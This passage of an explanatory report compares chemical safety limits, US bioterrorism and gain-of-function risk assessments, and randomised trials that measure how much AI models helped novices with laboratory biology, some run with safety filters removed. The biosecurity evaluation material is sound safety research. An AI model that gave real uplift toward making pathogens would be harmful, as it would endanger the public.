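This trend looks much more like a dose-response curve than anything in the Ishii study. JECFA set it aside because rates in undosed male mice at the same laboratory had previously ranged from 0% to 26.3%, female mice showed no increase, and nobody knew whether the males carried a bacterium that causes liver cancer. JECFA also objected that cancer becomes more common as animals age. The undosed mice aged too, so ageing alone would not produce the trend, but a high background rate makes chance differences more likely.

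One rat result is more troublesome. When dosing began before birth, breast cancer developed in 7.1% of females given 20 mg per kg and 15.7% of those given 100 mg per kg, compared with 5.3% of undosed females. The 15.7% rate is slightly above the top of the laboratory's historical range, 14.2%. If JECFA had accepted this study and taken 20 mg per kg as the NOAEL, dividing by 100 would have given a limit of 0.2 mg per kg, or 14 mg a day for a 70 kg adult, which is less than a tenth of the amount in a can.

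JECFA has a good biological reason to doubt that result, because the gut breaks aspartame down completely into two amino acids and methanol, all of which people also get from ordinary food, usually in larger amounts. JECFA also found no convincing sign that aspartame damages DNA, so it could assume a threshold instead of the straight-line relationship between dose and risk that regulators use for radiation. JECFA was probably right to keep the limit, but that decision depended more on how it judged the quality of the studies than on the division by 100.

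### Bisphenol A and the 20,000-fold cut

Manufacturers have used bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastic bottles and the linings of food cans, and small amounts of it get into food. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary tolerable intake of 4 micrograms (µg) per kg of body weight per day. In April 2023 it cut this 20,000-fold, to 0.2 nanograms (0.0002 µg). BfR, the German risk institute, rejected the new figure and published its own, which was a thousand times higher.

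EFSA's experts based the new limit on a study of mice whose mothers drank BPA during pregnancy and nursing (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*). The offspring had a larger percentage of Th17 cells in their spleens. These immune cells help fight fungal infections, but they also play a part in inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis. COT (2026), the British government's advisory committee on toxicity, describes each body's calculation. All amounts in the table are per kg of body weight per day.

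| | EFSA, 2015 | EFSA, 2023 | BfR, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Changed kidney weight in mice | More Th17 cells in mice | Lower sperm count in rats |
| Starting dose in the animals | 8,960 µg | about 0.53 µg | 26 µg in one study, 50 µg in another |
| Equivalent dose in people | 609 µg | 0.0082 µg | A range of estimates |
| Divided by | 150 | 50 | No single factor |
| Limit | 4 µg | 0.0002 µg | 0.2 µg |

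Nearly all of EFSA's cut came from basing the limit on effects on immune cells instead of kidneys, which lowered the starting dose about 17,000-fold. A new estimate of how people process BPA lowered the equivalent human dose by a further factor of 4.4. EFSA also divided by 50 instead of 150, mainly because it no longer applied a factor of six for gaps in the data, and this raised the limit threefold. Together these changes lowered the limit about 25,000-fold, or 20,000-fold after rounding.

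The mice with extra Th17 cells were not ill, but EFSA counted the increase as harmful because other evidence links these cells to disease. The European Medicines Agency disagreed. In a joint report with EFSA, EMA (2023) accepted that the cell counts had risen but wanted direct evidence that such a rise leads to disease. EFSA conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between the rise and the most common type of allergy, but maintained that the evidence as a whole was enough. The agencies said they could not agree, partly because their guidelines define harm differently.

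BfR made the same objection and also criticised the data. The mice lived in cages made of polycarbonate, a plastic made from BPA, and ate feed that nobody had tested for it, so their real dose is unknown. To convert mouse doses to human ones, EFSA used measurements from one or two animals over a single hour, although two other studies had followed enough animals for 24 hours. BfR estimated that this alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low. It also pointed to a large US study that checked rats for more than 530 possible immune effects and found no harm at doses up to 125 million times EFSA's limit. EFSA replied that the US study had not looked at Th17 cells in mice.

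Whether a change in cell counts is harmful is partly a matter of policy, and a cautious agency can reasonably treat it as harmful. The problems with the dose are more serious, because an assessor who doesn't know how much BPA the mice received can't calculate a limit to a fraction of a nanogram.

BfR's critics also chose which studies to rely on. In 2024 the FDA reviewed the two rat studies behind BfR's limit alongside two others that had found no effect on sperm. It considered the latter two stronger and kept its own NOAEL of 5 mg per kg. COT called the FDA's review clear and scientifically robust, but still thought the tolerable intake should be lowered, by less than EFSA had lowered it.

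These choices determine whether ordinary people's exposure counts as a risk. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* cites EFSA's 2015 estimate that adults took in roughly 0.2 to 1.1 µg per kg a day from food and till receipts. This intake is well under EFSA's old limit, between one and six times BfR's limit, and at least a thousand times EFSA's new one.

In December 2024 the European Union banned BPA in materials that touch food, with an 18-month phase-out from January 2025. The ban also covers chemically similar bisphenols, so manufacturers need other substitutes. In 2016 a Dutch government institute warned that most of the alternatives it listed lacked proper toxicity data.

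### A ban at any dose

In the US, the Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958 and extended to food colours in 1960, forbids the FDA to approve an additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the clause had no exception for trivial risks, in a case about dyes including one with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion.

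The FDA applied the clause in January 2025 to Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and cocktail cherries. Male rats fed large amounts had developed thyroid tumours. The FDA said that the hormonal mechanism behind these tumours does not occur in people and that people consume far less of the dye, but it revoked the approval because the law required it to. Food companies have until January 2027 to remove the dye. JECFA, which sets limits by dose, still allows 0.1 mg per kg of body weight a day.

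The Delaney Clause is easy to defend in court because the FDA needs only to show that the additive caused cancer in an animal, without choosing a dose-response curve or a safety factor. But the FDA must then treat a one-in-19-billion risk the same as a serious one. Whether aspartame caused the tumours in Soffritti's rats matters more in the United States than elsewhere, because an FDA finding that it did would require a ban, regardless of how many cans a day JECFA considered safe.

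### Threshold Limit Values

Limits for workplace air have a different weakness, which is that many of the legal ones in the US date from 1971. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association, publishes Threshold Limit Values, the concentrations it believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) turned several hundred of them into law, and most of those are still in force.

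In *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990), Roach and Rappaport checked ACGIH's limits against its own evidence. In the human studies cited in ACGIH's 1976 documentation, they found 158 data sets that gave both the workers' exposure and how many had been harmed. Where exposure was at or below the limit, most of the studies showed harm, and in eight cases every worker had been affected. The limits had little relation to how often workers were harmed, but they closely followed the exposures measured in the studies. The results were similar for the 1986 documentation. They concluded that the committee had been setting limits at levels that industry could already meet.

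Some of that correlation would exist even if the committee were unbiased, because researchers can study workers only at the concentrations that exist in factories, and a committee that relies on their studies will tend to choose limits in the same range. That doesn't explain why the committee called a concentration safe when its own sources reported harm at that level. Castleman and Ziem had suggested one reason in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988). They found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting the limits for 104 substances. ACGIH says that it considers only health and that its values are not designed to be legal standards.

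OSHA tried to update its limits in 1989, lowering 212 of them and adding 164 new ones, many taken from ACGIH's newer lists. A federal appeals court struck down all the changes in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each substance that workers faced a significant risk at existing exposures. The old limits went back into force, although their scientific basis was no better.

### The five questions for chemicals

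A laboratory can weigh an additive to the milligram, but the dose an animal or a person receives is less certain. The BPA mice may have absorbed additional BPA from their cages and feed, and the French researchers had to estimate aspartame intake from what people remembered eating.

Assessors decide which effects count as harm, and for BPA that decision changed the limit more than anything else did. Cancer and kidney damage are clearly harmful, but a change in immune cells may or may not lead to disease, and European agencies with access to the same studies disagreed on whether to count it.

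The data linking dose to harm come mostly from animals. These data can be very good, but for aspartame the accepted study shows no response, and assessors distrust the studies that do show one. For Threshold Limit Values, human data were often available, but the committee that set the values seems to have overlooked them.

Assessors set limits for people mainly by dividing doses from animal tests by 100, and nobody knows how much risk remains at those limits. The factor has lasted because regulators apply it to almost everything. JECFA chose it in 1957, so a manufacturer can hardly argue that it was chosen to hurt its product.

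The relation between dose and harm in the body is probably as stable for chemicals as for radiation, except where other chemicals alter it. Assessments of that relation are much less stable. *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* gives EFSA's 2007 tolerable intake for BPA as 50 µg per kg. By 2023, with no change in BPA's toxicity, EFSA had lowered that limit by a factor of 250,000.

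## Bioterrorism: the US attempt to quantify deliberate attacks

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to quantify the risk of biological attack. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment relied on specialists' estimates of what terrorists would do. This is hard to estimate because terrorists may adapt to defenses, for example by choosing a different disease when they learn that a government has stockpiled a vaccine against one.

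### The event tree

A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years so the government could decide which defences to fund. At officials' request, DHS ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths expected from each.

The method came from nuclear safety. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident with an event tree, which branches at each event that may or may not happen, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence.

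The most detailed public account of the DHS tree is *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review. The tree had 17 stages, from how often terrorists attempt attacks to whether anyone detects the release. Five stages were chances for the authorities to stop or detect the attack. The other 12 were decisions by the terrorists, such as the choice of target, which the model treated as random events, like the failure of a pump.

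For each branch, a group of specialists agreed on an expected probability and reportedly gave some indication of the range around it. A single agent's tree could need more than 5,000 distinct probabilities. According to the National Academies, most of the specialists worked at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a DHS contractor. DHS says intelligence analysts supplied the judgements about terrorists.

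To combine the results, a computer multiplied each scenario's probability by the deaths it would cause. Once terrorists had picked an agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in 10 billion and killed tens of thousands of people. With 30,000 deaths, it would add:

0.0000000001 × 30,000 = 0.000003 expected deaths

The sum for the largest tree covered 192,928 scenarios. The computer repeated the sum 500 times for each agent, each time drawing different probabilities from the specialists' ranges, to show how uncertain the total was. DHS then weighted each agent's total by the chance that terrorists would choose that agent and divided each result by the grand total, so that the risks of all 28 agents added up to 1.

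The specialists assigned about 80% of the probability to three of the agents. If they misjudged which agents terrorists prefer, the ranking would be wrong no matter how good the medical data were.

### Attackers who respond to defences

DHS had asked the National Research Council to check the method. In a review subtitled *A Call for Change*, the Council objected most strongly to the fixed probabilities for terrorists' decisions. It called relying only on such estimates "inappropriate" when the adversary is intelligent and resourceful. It wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each choice, but the DHS model took that probability as an input. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the estimated deaths would rise but the chance of terrorists choosing that agent would stay the same.

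For example, suppose terrorists can attack by route A, which would kill 100 people, or by route B, which would kill 60. Nine in ten past attacks used route A. The government can spend its whole budget defending route A or split it between the two.

| Defence | Deaths by route A | Deaths by route B | Forecast per attack, if 90% still use A | Deaths if attackers pick the deadlier route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
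| None | 100 | 60 | 96 | 100 |
| All on route A | 10 | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| Split | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

If a model treats the probability of attack by each route as fixed, spending everything on defending route A looks best, because the model forecasts only 15 deaths per attack with that defence in place. But terrorists who see the new defence will switch to route B and kill 60 people. Splitting the money between the routes would hold the toll to 45.

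Data from a thousand past attacks would give a very precise estimate of the 90% figure, but it would not fix the forecast, because the figure describes what terrorists chose when route A had no defence. A dose-response curve still applies after a defence is added. If a hospital builds a lead wall, the dose falls, and the same curve gives the harm from the radiation that gets through.

The National Academies chapter adds that any attack, even a foiled one, would probably change every probability in the tree, so DHS would have to re-estimate them all. Unlike further years of data on the bomb survivors, a new terrorist attack can make the earlier records less useful.

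In the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee proposed several replacements. The simplest keeps the tree but has the terrorist take whichever branch leads to the most expected damage. Another has three steps, like the table. The government chooses its defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The committee also suggested game theory, and exercises in which people play the terrorists and try to win. It acknowledged that the three-step model is very conservative, because it assumes the worst possible attack.

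DHS (2008), replying to a draft of the review, said that this overestimates terrorists. Even the US government, after years of modelling, could not always predict how many people a biological attack would kill, so a terrorist group could hardly be sure of picking the deadliest option. In the invented example, terrorists who wrongly believed that route B would kill only five people would stay with route A, where the defence would limit deaths to ten. DHS would need to know what terrorists believed about each option to predict their choice, and it said no such data existed.

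DHS also said that its analysts had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. That is a reasonable argument for the numbers as a description of 2006. But the assessment was supposed to help choose new defences, and the analysts would have had to give new probabilities for each one under consideration.

The two sides disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests, and neither could measure what a terrorist would do next. DHS consulted outside experts, who considered fixed probabilities reasonable or at least debatable, and the published review recommends models of intelligent adversaries in addition to event trees.

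### A ranking without a total

The committee also objected that DHS divided every result by the grand total, which it did not publish. If cheap detectors and faster quarantine cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the published numbers would not change, because each agent's share of the total would stay the same. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, similarly complained that the assessment did not indicate how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

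DHS replied that its customers in the White House wanted relative risk, and that it could restore the absolute figures at the "push of a button". But the relative scale also hid mistakes. One formula in the model calculated how many attacks a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it. If each further attack had a 90% chance of succeeding, the correct answer would be 10. The original formula gave 1.25, and a corrected version from DHS's contractor gave 91. DHS admitted the error but pointed out that it cancelled out of the ranking, and said it would have changed absolute risk by only a factor of two. A reader could not have told from the ranking whether the total was wrong by a factor of two or of ten.

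The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had fixed it. DHS thought this went much too far, because the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". For the 2008 edition, DHS added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment, but kept a relative scale. It postponed work on decision models until fiscal year 2009. DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable".

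### The gain-of-function assessment

Eight years later another team tried to quantify biological risk, this time mainly from accidents. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for such research where it was expected to make influenza or two coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The National Institutes of Health then hired Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, to inform the federal advisory board on biosecurity, according to the firm's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2024).

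Gryphon calculated the risk of an accident by multiplying together the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and the harm of a global outbreak (Casagrande 2016, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*).

The first of these numbers was the problem. Most laboratory releases start with a human mistake, such as a spill or a cut, and Casagrande told a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences that almost nobody had recorded how often people in biology laboratories make them. Gryphon found data on animal bites and borrowed the rest from other industries. It therefore reported the risk of altered pathogens mainly as a multiple of the risk of ordinary ones. If staff make the same mistakes with both, the unknown error rate cancels:

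(error rate × escape chance × deaths, altered strain) ÷ (error rate × escape chance × deaths, ordinary strain)

For one kind of altered seasonal flu, Gryphon estimated that an outbreak would be two to three times as likely to escape control and could kill ten times as many people. The risk would therefore be 20 to 30 times as high, whatever the error rate.

The team could estimate absolute probabilities for what happens after an infection. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes the draft's figures for seasonal flu. About 2% of laboratory infections would start a local outbreak, and about 20% of those outbreaks would become a pandemic, so 0.4% of infections would lead to a pandemic.

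The draft also gave an absolute estimate for the whole chain, but with a guess at its base. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories over 20 years. It assumed that three had gone unnoticed, and calculated that a pandemic would follow once every 750 to 5,000 years. The rounded figures give a result inside that range:

3 infections ÷ 20 years = 0.15 a year

0.15 × 0.4% = 0.0006 pandemics a year, or one in about 1,700 years

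With one unnoticed infection, the interval would be 5,000 years, and with ten it would be 500. Klotz, a biosecurity specialist who wanted some of the research banned, thought three was probably too few, because a researcher who catches flu will usually assume it came from outside the laboratory. Klotz also disputed Gryphon's estimate of a 0.4% chance that a single infected person would start a pandemic. Another published model puts that chance at 10% to 30%, which would make Gryphon's figure about 50 times too low and shorten the interval to 33 years.

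For theft and sabotage, Gryphon calculated a break-even rate rather than a probability. The risk would match that from accidents if someone covertly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years. Such an event could be much rarer than a laboratory infection and still be as dangerous, because laboratory staff have health checks and isolation rules and the public does not. Casagrande judged from past incidents that security deserved as much attention as safety. The break-even rate is more robust than a forecast because it depends on how outbreaks spread and how often accidents happen, so it stays the same when thieves change their plans. People must still judge whether the real rate is above or below it.

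Gryphon used an even simpler approach to assess the risk that published research would be misused. If the methods for creating a dangerous trait were already in print, it judged that publishing more would add little or no risk.

Even the relative results were hard to use, because nobody had agreed how much risk was acceptable from work on unaltered pathogens. Casagrande asked whether a hundredfold increase in a low risk should stop an experiment when a laboratory down the hall was handling something more dangerous. He thought much of the public dispute came from different answers to this risk-management question.

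### The five questions for bioterrorism

Neither assessment has a dose comparable to a radiation dose. An investigator could in principle measure how much of an agent terrorists released or how many people it first infected, but only after the attack. Whether an attack happens depends on the terrorists' skill and intentions, which have no unit of measurement.

The harm is easier to define. DHS ranked agents by deaths, and the committee agreed that death and illness should come first and that economic and environmental losses should be added.

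The data are best for what happens after a release. Doctors have treated most of the diseases, epidemiologists have watched many spread, and engineers can model how air moves through a building. DHS drew its disease figures from more than 2,800 articles. The National Research Council thought DHS's contagion model still needed data that did not exist, especially for recently discovered pathogens. DHS answered that the council's committee had reviewed a model planned for 2008, and that it had used this type of model for only six of the 28 agents in 2006.

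Experts can disagree even when they have good data. In an email that DHS quotes, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch recalled that leading modellers disagreed for years about how to respond to a smallpox attack, despite excellent records of past epidemics. They eventually traced the dispute to assumptions about when patients become infectious and how fast health officials would react, both of which evidence can inform.

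Extrapolating from animals to people is harder for viruses than for chemicals. Toxicologists divide a rat's dose by 100 to set a human limit, but Casagrande said it was impossible to convert a virus's spread between caged ferrets into its spread through a city, which also depends on people's immunity and behaviour.

People's immunity to flu changes over time. Gryphon revised its list of the riskiest pandemic flu strains after allowing for the protection people had gained from the 2009 pandemic. But scientists understand why immunity changes and can track it with blood tests. Terrorists' choices are harder to model because they can change as soon as terrorists learn of a new defence. Risk models for AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks face the same difficulty.

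## Biology trials: how much AI helps people in the laboratory

The US assessments of biological attack depended heavily on guesses about what attackers could and would do. Researchers can't run experiments on what terrorists choose, but they can measure how much AI helps untrained people in a laboratory. They set everyone the same harmless work and give a randomly chosen half an AI model. These trials are the closest thing in AI risk research to a toxicology experiment that feeds a chemical to some rats and not to others.

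The early studies involved no laboratory work. In 2024 the research institute RAND and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each asked volunteers to plan biological attacks, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI, though the models they used are long obsolete. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, by a co-author of the largest laboratory trial. That result didn't show whether a novice using o3 could do the work by hand.

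### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Each worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

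The work imitated the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that causes no disease. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

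Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three-quarters of the time (P = 0.759).

The results for each task, including a warm-up and an extension outside the core three, look slightly better for AI:

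| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting accurately (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant by the usual standard, though the difference on the cell task comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of those without it, which is a significant difference. People with AI also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

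Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although they put the probability that it helped at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

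The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. These 21 results are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for a while. AI probably helped people begin and get further, but it is unclear whether it helped more of them finish.

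Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while the people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

### How many people a trial needs

Only nine people finished the core tasks, far fewer than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that groups of 75 would have been large enough to detect. A panel of subject specialists and forecasters with strong records predicted 12% and 27%.

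If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, about ten people in a group of 77 would finish with AI, compared with about five in a group of the same size without it. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such groups by three or four people, so a real difference of five would often be hard to distinguish from chance.

The trial size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling can be calculated in three steps. The first multiplies each group's success rate by its failure rate and adds the two products, which gives the chance variation. The second divides this sum by the square of the difference between the success rates. The third multiplies the result by 7.85, a constant set by the 80% target and the usual 5% significance level.

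(0.066 × 0.934) + (0.132 × 0.868) = 0.176

0.176 ÷ 0.066² = about 40.5

40.5 × 7.85 = about 320 people in each group

Active Site tested only for a benefit from AI, not for harm, which lowers the requirement to about 250. The trial had less than a third of that and, by the researchers' own calculation, a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

If the true effect is the 1.4-fold increase in the pooled estimate, a trial would need about 1,600 people per group to detect it in the main outcome. Detecting a small effect takes a large sample, which is also why Weinberg needed billions of mice. A trial needs far fewer people when success is more common, and 80 per group would be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40%.

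This problem was much worse in a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had only ten participants. Employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to get bacteria to produce a small protein, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The results favoured AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. With five people in each group, even four successes against one would happen by chance one time in ten. The pilot was more useful as practice for running such studies than as a measurement of how much AI helps.

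### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many biologists expect AI to help little in the laboratory because the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily get from text. A written recipe doesn't teach anyone what healthy cells look like, for example. Extrapolating from 2025 models to later ones requires knowing why Active Site's novices failed. If they lacked tacit knowledge, better chatbots may not help later novices much, but if the models gave them bad advice, uplift should grow as the advice improves.

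In the DNA task, a lack of tacit knowledge seemed to be what held people back. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the task, and 56 of them were recorded as requesting the right ones. Only 12 succeeded. On those figures, 44 people had the right materials but failed at the lab work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) gave a different account in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, went through the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA, and had then used the wrong ones. The team recoded each person by what they used in their last attempt, and found that 27 had used the wrong pieces and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method.

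| DNA task, AI group | Original records | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a plan that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked even if carried out perfectly. The models often made mistakes in choosing the pieces, although this is done by comparing sequences on a screen, where one would expect AI to be most useful.

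The 41% may overestimate bench skill. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful workers, and some of the 31 would no doubt have failed later anyway. The recoding does not change the trial's result of 12 successes in the AI group and 14 in the other.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle badly written questions much better. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32%, compared with 16% in the actual AI group and 18% in the internet group. Under this optimistic estimate, the success rate doubles without any improvement in laboratory skills. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the newer models to a new group of novices.

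Some researchers doubt that tacit knowledge was ever much of a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on it as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. A single case can't establish a success rate, and making explosives differs from making viruses. Still, a trial of paid students measures average performance and could miss the few unusually determined people a threat model is meant to cover.

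### The same models on a screen

Novices gained far more from AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The participants with AI could use many of the same models as Active Site's participants, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.

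AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but 17% is about three and a half times 5%, and the paper labels the interval it gives, 2.63 to 6.87, as one for odds. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5% and experts 22%, though the experts had at most half an hour per question. Ten people with non-scientific backgrounds took all the written tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it, so the result depends on fewer people than the total of 57 suggests.

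AI made no clear difference on one long exercise about designing a virus experiment. Novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key published paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models had refused to help, which makes the result less reliable. If their explanation is right, some of AI's advantage on the other problems came from finding information, which helps less with practical problems such as keeping cells alive.

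Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, and novices with AI scored 25%. Testing a model by itself can therefore overstate how well a person will do with its help, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work.

Models of the same generation multiplied novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks by about 3.5 and their laboratory success by perhaps 1.4, though the interval for the laboratory figure includes no effect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Two studies with different tasks and different people are not enough to set a standard factor that a regulator could use to convert the first figure into the second, as toxicologists divide a rat's dose by 100.

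Novices with a laboratory robot might gain more from AI than Active Site's participants did, because a robot removes much of the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, a model wrote the instructions for a pipetting robot to assemble DNA. A person loaded the instructions and passed any error messages back to the model but corrected nothing.

Developers of newer tests mostly acknowledge the gap between test performance and laboratory results. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan DNA work and states that it does not measure whether they improve results at the bench. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from published charts may miss the mess of ordinary laboratory work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*,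 gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports on a survey of researchers who used AI a great deal but found it less helpful in the laboratory.

### Two doses and no curve

Active Site tested only two doses, AI and no AI, whereas the laboratory in the invented rat study tested six. Two points could fit a straight line, an S-shaped curve or a threshold just above the higher dose, so we can't infer from them what a stronger model would do.

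The higher dose, access to AI, also changed during the experiment, as participants in that group got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. By September 2026, Reilly and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra.

Hong and colleagues looked for a dose-response relation inside the AI group, where some participants hardly used the models and others generated up to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of words). Heavier users had no statistically significant advantage in succeeding at the cell task, and the researchers say this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship". That conclusion is too strong, because participants chose their own doses, and someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which would hide a real benefit. The interval is also wide enough to include a substantial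 positive effect.

An expert body might be tempted to treat mid-2025 models as a no-effect level, since the trial found no significant increase. That would repeat the weakness of the NOAEL. The equivalent of a benchmark dose would start from the cautious end of the uncertainty range, which for the main outcome is a 2.62-fold increase, the same figure as in the pooled estimate:

6.6% × 2.62 = 17%

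On this reading, the trial justifies planning for up to 17% of such novices to complete the core tasks with mid-2025 models. The figure applies only to those models, which newer ones have since replaced.

A real dose-response curve would need several generations of models, tested on the same tasks and scored the same way. It would also need people at several levels of skill, because those who already know some biology may ask better questions and catch more mistakes. Four levels of AI (none, and models from three different years) and three levels of skill make 12 groups. At 320 people each, that is 3,840 participants. The number actually needed would be lower, since skilled people succeed more often and a trend analysis can use data from all the groups. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so a trial with 3,840 participants would cost about $48 million even if the cost rose in proportion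 to the number of people.

The main obstacle to further trials may be staffing rather than money. The trial's co-author writes in the METR post that most of the cost is fixed and that skilled staff are harder to find, since four people worked on the trial for over a year. The post proposes a trial roughly every six months, not tied to any model's release, to check whether the quicker computer tests still predict anything. If each trial used the same tasks, the results would gradually form a curve. Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial and that the method could extend to other groups, such as PhD students. No second laboratory trial of comparable size appears to have been published by early December 2026.

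Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts. This is a serious gap, because a trained biologist with bad intentions is closer to being able to make a weapon than a student is, and a small uplift could matter more. AI companies have tested experts on written plans, but writing a plan doesn't show that someone could produce a virus. According to the METR post, expert trials are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Researchers on cyber attack have gone further. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants in different skill tiers.

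### The five questions for biology trials

The dose of AI in these trials has no unit. "Access to the best models of mid-2025" describes a list of products, and people used them very differently. Four in ten of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could have analysed pictures of their cells. The models' test scores would provide a number, but *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks in such tests are no longer informative, although a harder set still is.

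None of these trials measured harm, which would have been unethical. Active Site counted the people who completed harmless laboratory work. It supplied the laboratory and materials, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. In the formula for expected harm, a trial like this helps estimate part of one term, the probability of success, but not the number of attempts or the deaths from each.

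The data linking AI to laboratory success are good but scarce. People did the laboratory work, the researchers assigned them to groups at random and published their plan beforehand, and the judges did not know who was in which group. Few of the animal studies used to set chemical limits are as relevant to the people those limits protect. However, there has been only one sizable trial of this kind, and its main outcome was based on nine successes.

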